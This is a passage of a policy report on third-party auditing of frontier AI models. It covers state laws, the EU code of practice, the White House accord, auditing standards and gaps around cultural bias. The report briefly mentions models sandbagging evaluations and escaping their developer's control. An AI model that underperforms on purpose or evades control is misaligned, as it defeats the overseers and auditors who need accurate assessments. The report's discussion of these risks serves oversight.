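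California has since passed two laws about the auditors themselves. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The statute in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the auditors' technical staff, independence, and handling of conflicts of interest. Auditors may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the results.

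No developer has to hire one of these organisations. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. A developer might still want an audit because, if someone sued it over harm caused by its model, an audit that followed the state's standards would be relevant but not conclusive evidence. An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to set minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California State Assembly. The final law has no commission and leaves open the choice of safety standards for AI systems.

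The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules.

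Lawmakers weakened the rules on auditors changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job at the company only while they are taking part in the audit. They must also decline an audit if a relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which may exclude some recent employees. But an auditor could still join the developer within days of signing a favourable report.

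University researchers who send paired prompts to a public chatbot probably won't have to register. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, and outsiders with black-box access can't see those. If AB 1405 uses the term in the same way, these researchers can keep calling their experiments audits without registering.

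Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 became law on 8 April 2026 and took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes it in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* as an instruction to recommend legislation for licensing auditors. But the text in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible. Under the companion act, Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426*, the commission would study licensing only if it first recommended such a framework. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026.

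| Law | Main requirement | Start | Must developers have an audit? | Could it cover bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish a safety framework and model reports | January 2026 | No | No, only catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar disclosures | January 2027 | No | No, only catastrophic risk |
| California SB 813 | State publishes criteria for designating verification organisations | Criteria due by January 2028 | No | Yes, since it covers AI risks in general |
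| California AB 1405 | Auditors of covered AI systems register | January 2029 | No | Probably, for audits of compliance with discrimination law |
| Virginia HB 797 | Commission studies a possible framework | Report due November 2026 | No | Hardly, since it concerns injury and property damage |

### Outside evaluators in the EU code

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The commitment to use outside evaluators is in a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the act.

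Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test these models, in addition to testing by their own staff. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The second exception is reasonable because so few evaluators are available, but a developer that offered poor access or too little time could also end up with no applicants.

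Signatories also commit to giving some outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and a version with few safeguards. This is more access than Illinois guarantees. But these evaluators study the model's risks, while the developer itself assesses whether it has followed its safety framework. An Illinois auditor would check the framework and might never examine the model. A developer subject to both would get something closer to the full audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, but in two parts, possibly done by people who don't communicate with each other.

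A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show in another way that it complies with the act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also check a developer's claims by evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, a power no American state has.

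### The White House accord

Six American companies made a looser promise on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest companies in the industry, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should assess whether the controls are working. A committee of independent board members should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. This is a sensible structure,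 similar to the one large companies already use for their accounts.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan reports that they agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim, but are not committed, to have the board committee meet by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for starting or finishing their work.

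The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle their minimum standards, even though under ISO/IEC's vocabulary, requirements have to exist before an audit begins. Hiring auditors early could help if they point out which standards would be impossible to check. But it could also let a company and its auditor agree on standards the company already meets, and the auditor would then be judging compliance with rules it had helped write.

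The auditor's task is also unclear. In September it was to assess whether controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a December White House statement that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is one of the controls an auditor is supposed to assess, so if the auditor does the monitoring, someone else has to check whether it works. The wording may just be loose, but a company could satisfy it by buying a monitoring service.

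Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deceptive, as it has with promises in privacy policies. But an administration that prefers self-policing seems unlikely to bring such a case.

The accord also doesn't require anyone to approve the auditors. In a *Fortune* opinion piece with a headline about a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. Schellman also certified Anthropic's AI management system in January 2025. The question is still fair, because the accord would let a company choose METR, an accounting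 firm or a newly founded start-up.

Federal law could replace both the accord and the Illinois audits. Illinois would let developers comply instead with a federal measure that required equivalent independent audits. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it requires nothing. Members of Congress have proposed several frontier AI bills, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The table compares the three instruments under which developers must, or have promised to, bring in outsiders.

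| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Six companies |
| What outsiders examine | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework | The model's systemic risks | Whether internal controls work |
| Standard | The act, the framework and "generally accepted auditing standards" | The code's requirements for testing | Companies' own minimum standards, due in January 2027 |
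| Access | "All materials reasonably necessary" | Adequate for the tests, including to versions with few safeguards | Left to the companies |
| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest | Qualified independent evaluators | An independent external auditor or evaluator |
| Where results go | Public summary and redacted report | EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Committee of the board |
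| Start | January 2028 | In use since August 2025; fines under the AI Act possible since August 2026 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the AI Act | None |
| Bias | Not covered | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | Not among the listed risks |

### Standards an auditor could use

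The "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois act don't yet exist for frontier AI. Accountants have general standards for checking a client's claims about almost anything, and these would help an auditor plan her work, keep records and word her conclusion. They don't cover how many prompts she needs to test a model or how to tell whether it is sandbagging.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and American lawmakers often start from it. The Transparency Coalition calls it the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk, which is an exaggeration, since ISO/IEC published a standard for AI management in the same year. The NIST framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. An auditor can use it to organise her questions, but it is voluntary and has no pass mark, so two companies could both follow it and accept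 very different levels of risk.

NIST's framework is unusually useful for bias because it lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside safety and security. It covers bias that comes from institutions and human judgement as well as from data. This part may not last, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the framework. Illinois developers must describe how they incorporate national standards, so a change at NIST could alter their own frameworks, but only where it concerned catastrophic risk.

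ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that Schellman used at Anthropic, sets requirements for a management system. A company needs a policy on AI, a process for assessing risks, and a way to consider how its systems affect individuals, groups and societies. Unlike NIST's framework, the standard has definite requirements that an auditor can certify a company against. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. But the certificate covers how a company works, so even a company with excellent procedures could find that its chatbot gives poor advice in Hausa, record the problem properly, accept the risk and keep its certificate.

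The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has published minimum operating conditions covering independence, access and transparency. Conditions like these help most when many evaluators insist on them, because otherwise a developer can choose an evaluator that accepts weaker terms. Readers can also ask whether an assessment met the conditions without having to study the contract. But the conditions only describe how an evaluator should be able to work, so an assessment can meet them and still use a poor test.

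The UK government has concentrated on developing the auditing profession. Its roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, planned a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assurers need, as steps towards professional certification. This is slower than California's register but may produce a more useful list of auditors, because registration is weak evidence of competence until there is agreement on what auditors should know. For cultural bias, the skills would have to include translation, survey methods and recruiting evaluators from minority groups.

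### Why frontier laws leave out bias

Illinois defines catastrophic risk so narrowly that cultural bias alone could not meet the definition. A single incident must contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Suppose a chatbot gave ten million people bad inheritance advice and each lost $200. The $2 billion loss would not qualify, because it would be spread over millions of conversations and the model would have done none of those three things.

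The act comes closest to addressing culture by requiring developers to list the languages each new model supports in the report they publish with it. An auditor would check that the list was there, but wouldn't have to check whether the model was any good in those languages, or whether "supports Amharic" meant more than producing Amharic text. A small amendment requiring developers to publish one test result for each language they claim to support could help a great deal, because auditors could verify the results with the access they already have.

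The narrow definition is reasonable because deaths and cyberattacks are easier to agree on than fairness, and a law with fewer subjects is easier to pass and enforce. But Illinois also allows only the state to regulate frontier models, so Chicago could not fill the gap by requiring bias audits of those models, as New York City tried to do for hiring tools.

The EU code covers a more open-ended set of risks. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider other possible systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. If a developer decided that its model could cause large-scale discrimination, outside evaluators would have to test for this unless an exception applied. But the developer makes that decision and has little reason to add to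 its own work.

Discrimination law covers bias mostly in decisions about particular people. Since January 2026, for instance, Illinois employers may not use AI in hiring if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. The duty falls on the employer, who usually can't see the training data or the developer's tests. But in 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim against Workday, which supplies screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. It's uncertain whether a similar claim would reach the company that trained the model underneath such software, which is one step further from the employer.

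Federal agencies have also become less likely to pursue disparate-impact cases, which challenge neutral-looking rules that harm one group more than another. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give these cases low priority. People can still bring such cases themselves under several laws, but they need evidence that rejected applicants rarely have.

The EU's AI Act deals with bias most directly in "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit or school admissions. Their providers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also consider where and in what setting people will use the system, which is probably the closest any of these laws comes to requiring attention to culture. For most of these systems, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside auditor. In November 2025, the Commission proposed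 delaying these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

All these rules leave a gap for cultural bias that isn't clearly illegal discrimination. If a bank's chatbot turns down Ibrahim's loan because of his name, he may have a legal claim. If a general chatbot misdescribes his family's inheritance customs, or advises him as though he had grown up in California, no discrimination law clearly applies. The best basis for a legal challenge may be the developer's own advertising. A company that says it serves all cultures equally well, when its own tests show that it doesn't, risks breaking consumer-protection law. Its safest legal response is to stop making the claim, but auditors would then have no claim to verify.

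### "Unbiased" models in federal procurement

A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", addresses bias in the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires agencies to procure only models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Fortune connected the campaign that includes this order with Anthropic's test of political even-handedness.

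The order sets out two principles. A "truth-seeking" model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admits uncertainty. An "ideologically neutral" model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't distort its answers in favour of dogmas such as DEI. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders.

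December 2025 guidance from the Office of Management and Budget directs agencies to put both principles into their contracts. Agencies collect documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies but don't need an outside audit. They therefore give considerable weight to a vendor's account of its intentions, although testing the model's answers would be better evidence of neutrality.

Fairness researchers usually judge bias by results. If a paired-prompt test finds a gap of four percentage points between the names Lars and Ibrahim, they call it bias even if no one intended it. The order mainly concerns what developers build in on purpose. An accidental gap of that size would probably not breach its neutrality principle, but a deliberate attempt to close the gap might attract suspicion, depending on the method.

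The same correction can reduce bias under one definition and introduce it under the other. If 30% of a country's surgeons are women but an image generator shows women in only 5% of its pictures of surgeons, raising that share to 30% would make the pictures more accurate, and a developer could defend the change under either definition. Raising it to 50% would satisfy a researcher who wanted equal representation, but under the order it could count as manipulating how the model represents the sexes, which the order classes as DEI.

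The concepts the order associates with DEI, which include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", can cause the same trouble. If a manager asks how to make hiring fairer, a chatbot might suggest hiding applicants' names because interviewers can favour familiar ones without realising it. A fairness researcher would regard this as ordinary advice supported by résumé experiments. A federal buyer could treat it as evidence of ideology, or could accept it as accurate because the order also requires respect for scientific inquiry. The order's wording doesn't settle which principle should take priority.

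The definitions agree more than the political argument suggests. The order also includes race and sex discrimination in what it opposes, so both sides should want applications that differ only in race or sex to be treated the same. A paired-prompt test can check this without assuming a theory of why groups differ. An auditor working for a federal agency could start with that test, publish any gaps in treatment, whichever group they favor, and report results on representation separately.

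Testing models against either principle would not reveal the Western lean in their survey answers. The order was written with American political disputes in mind, and a model could treat Republicans and Democrats evenly and still advise a newly married woman in Lagos as though she lived in Ohio. An agency that advises immigrants or refugees through a chatbot could buy a model that met every federal neutrality requirement without knowing whether those people would understand the advice or be able to follow it.
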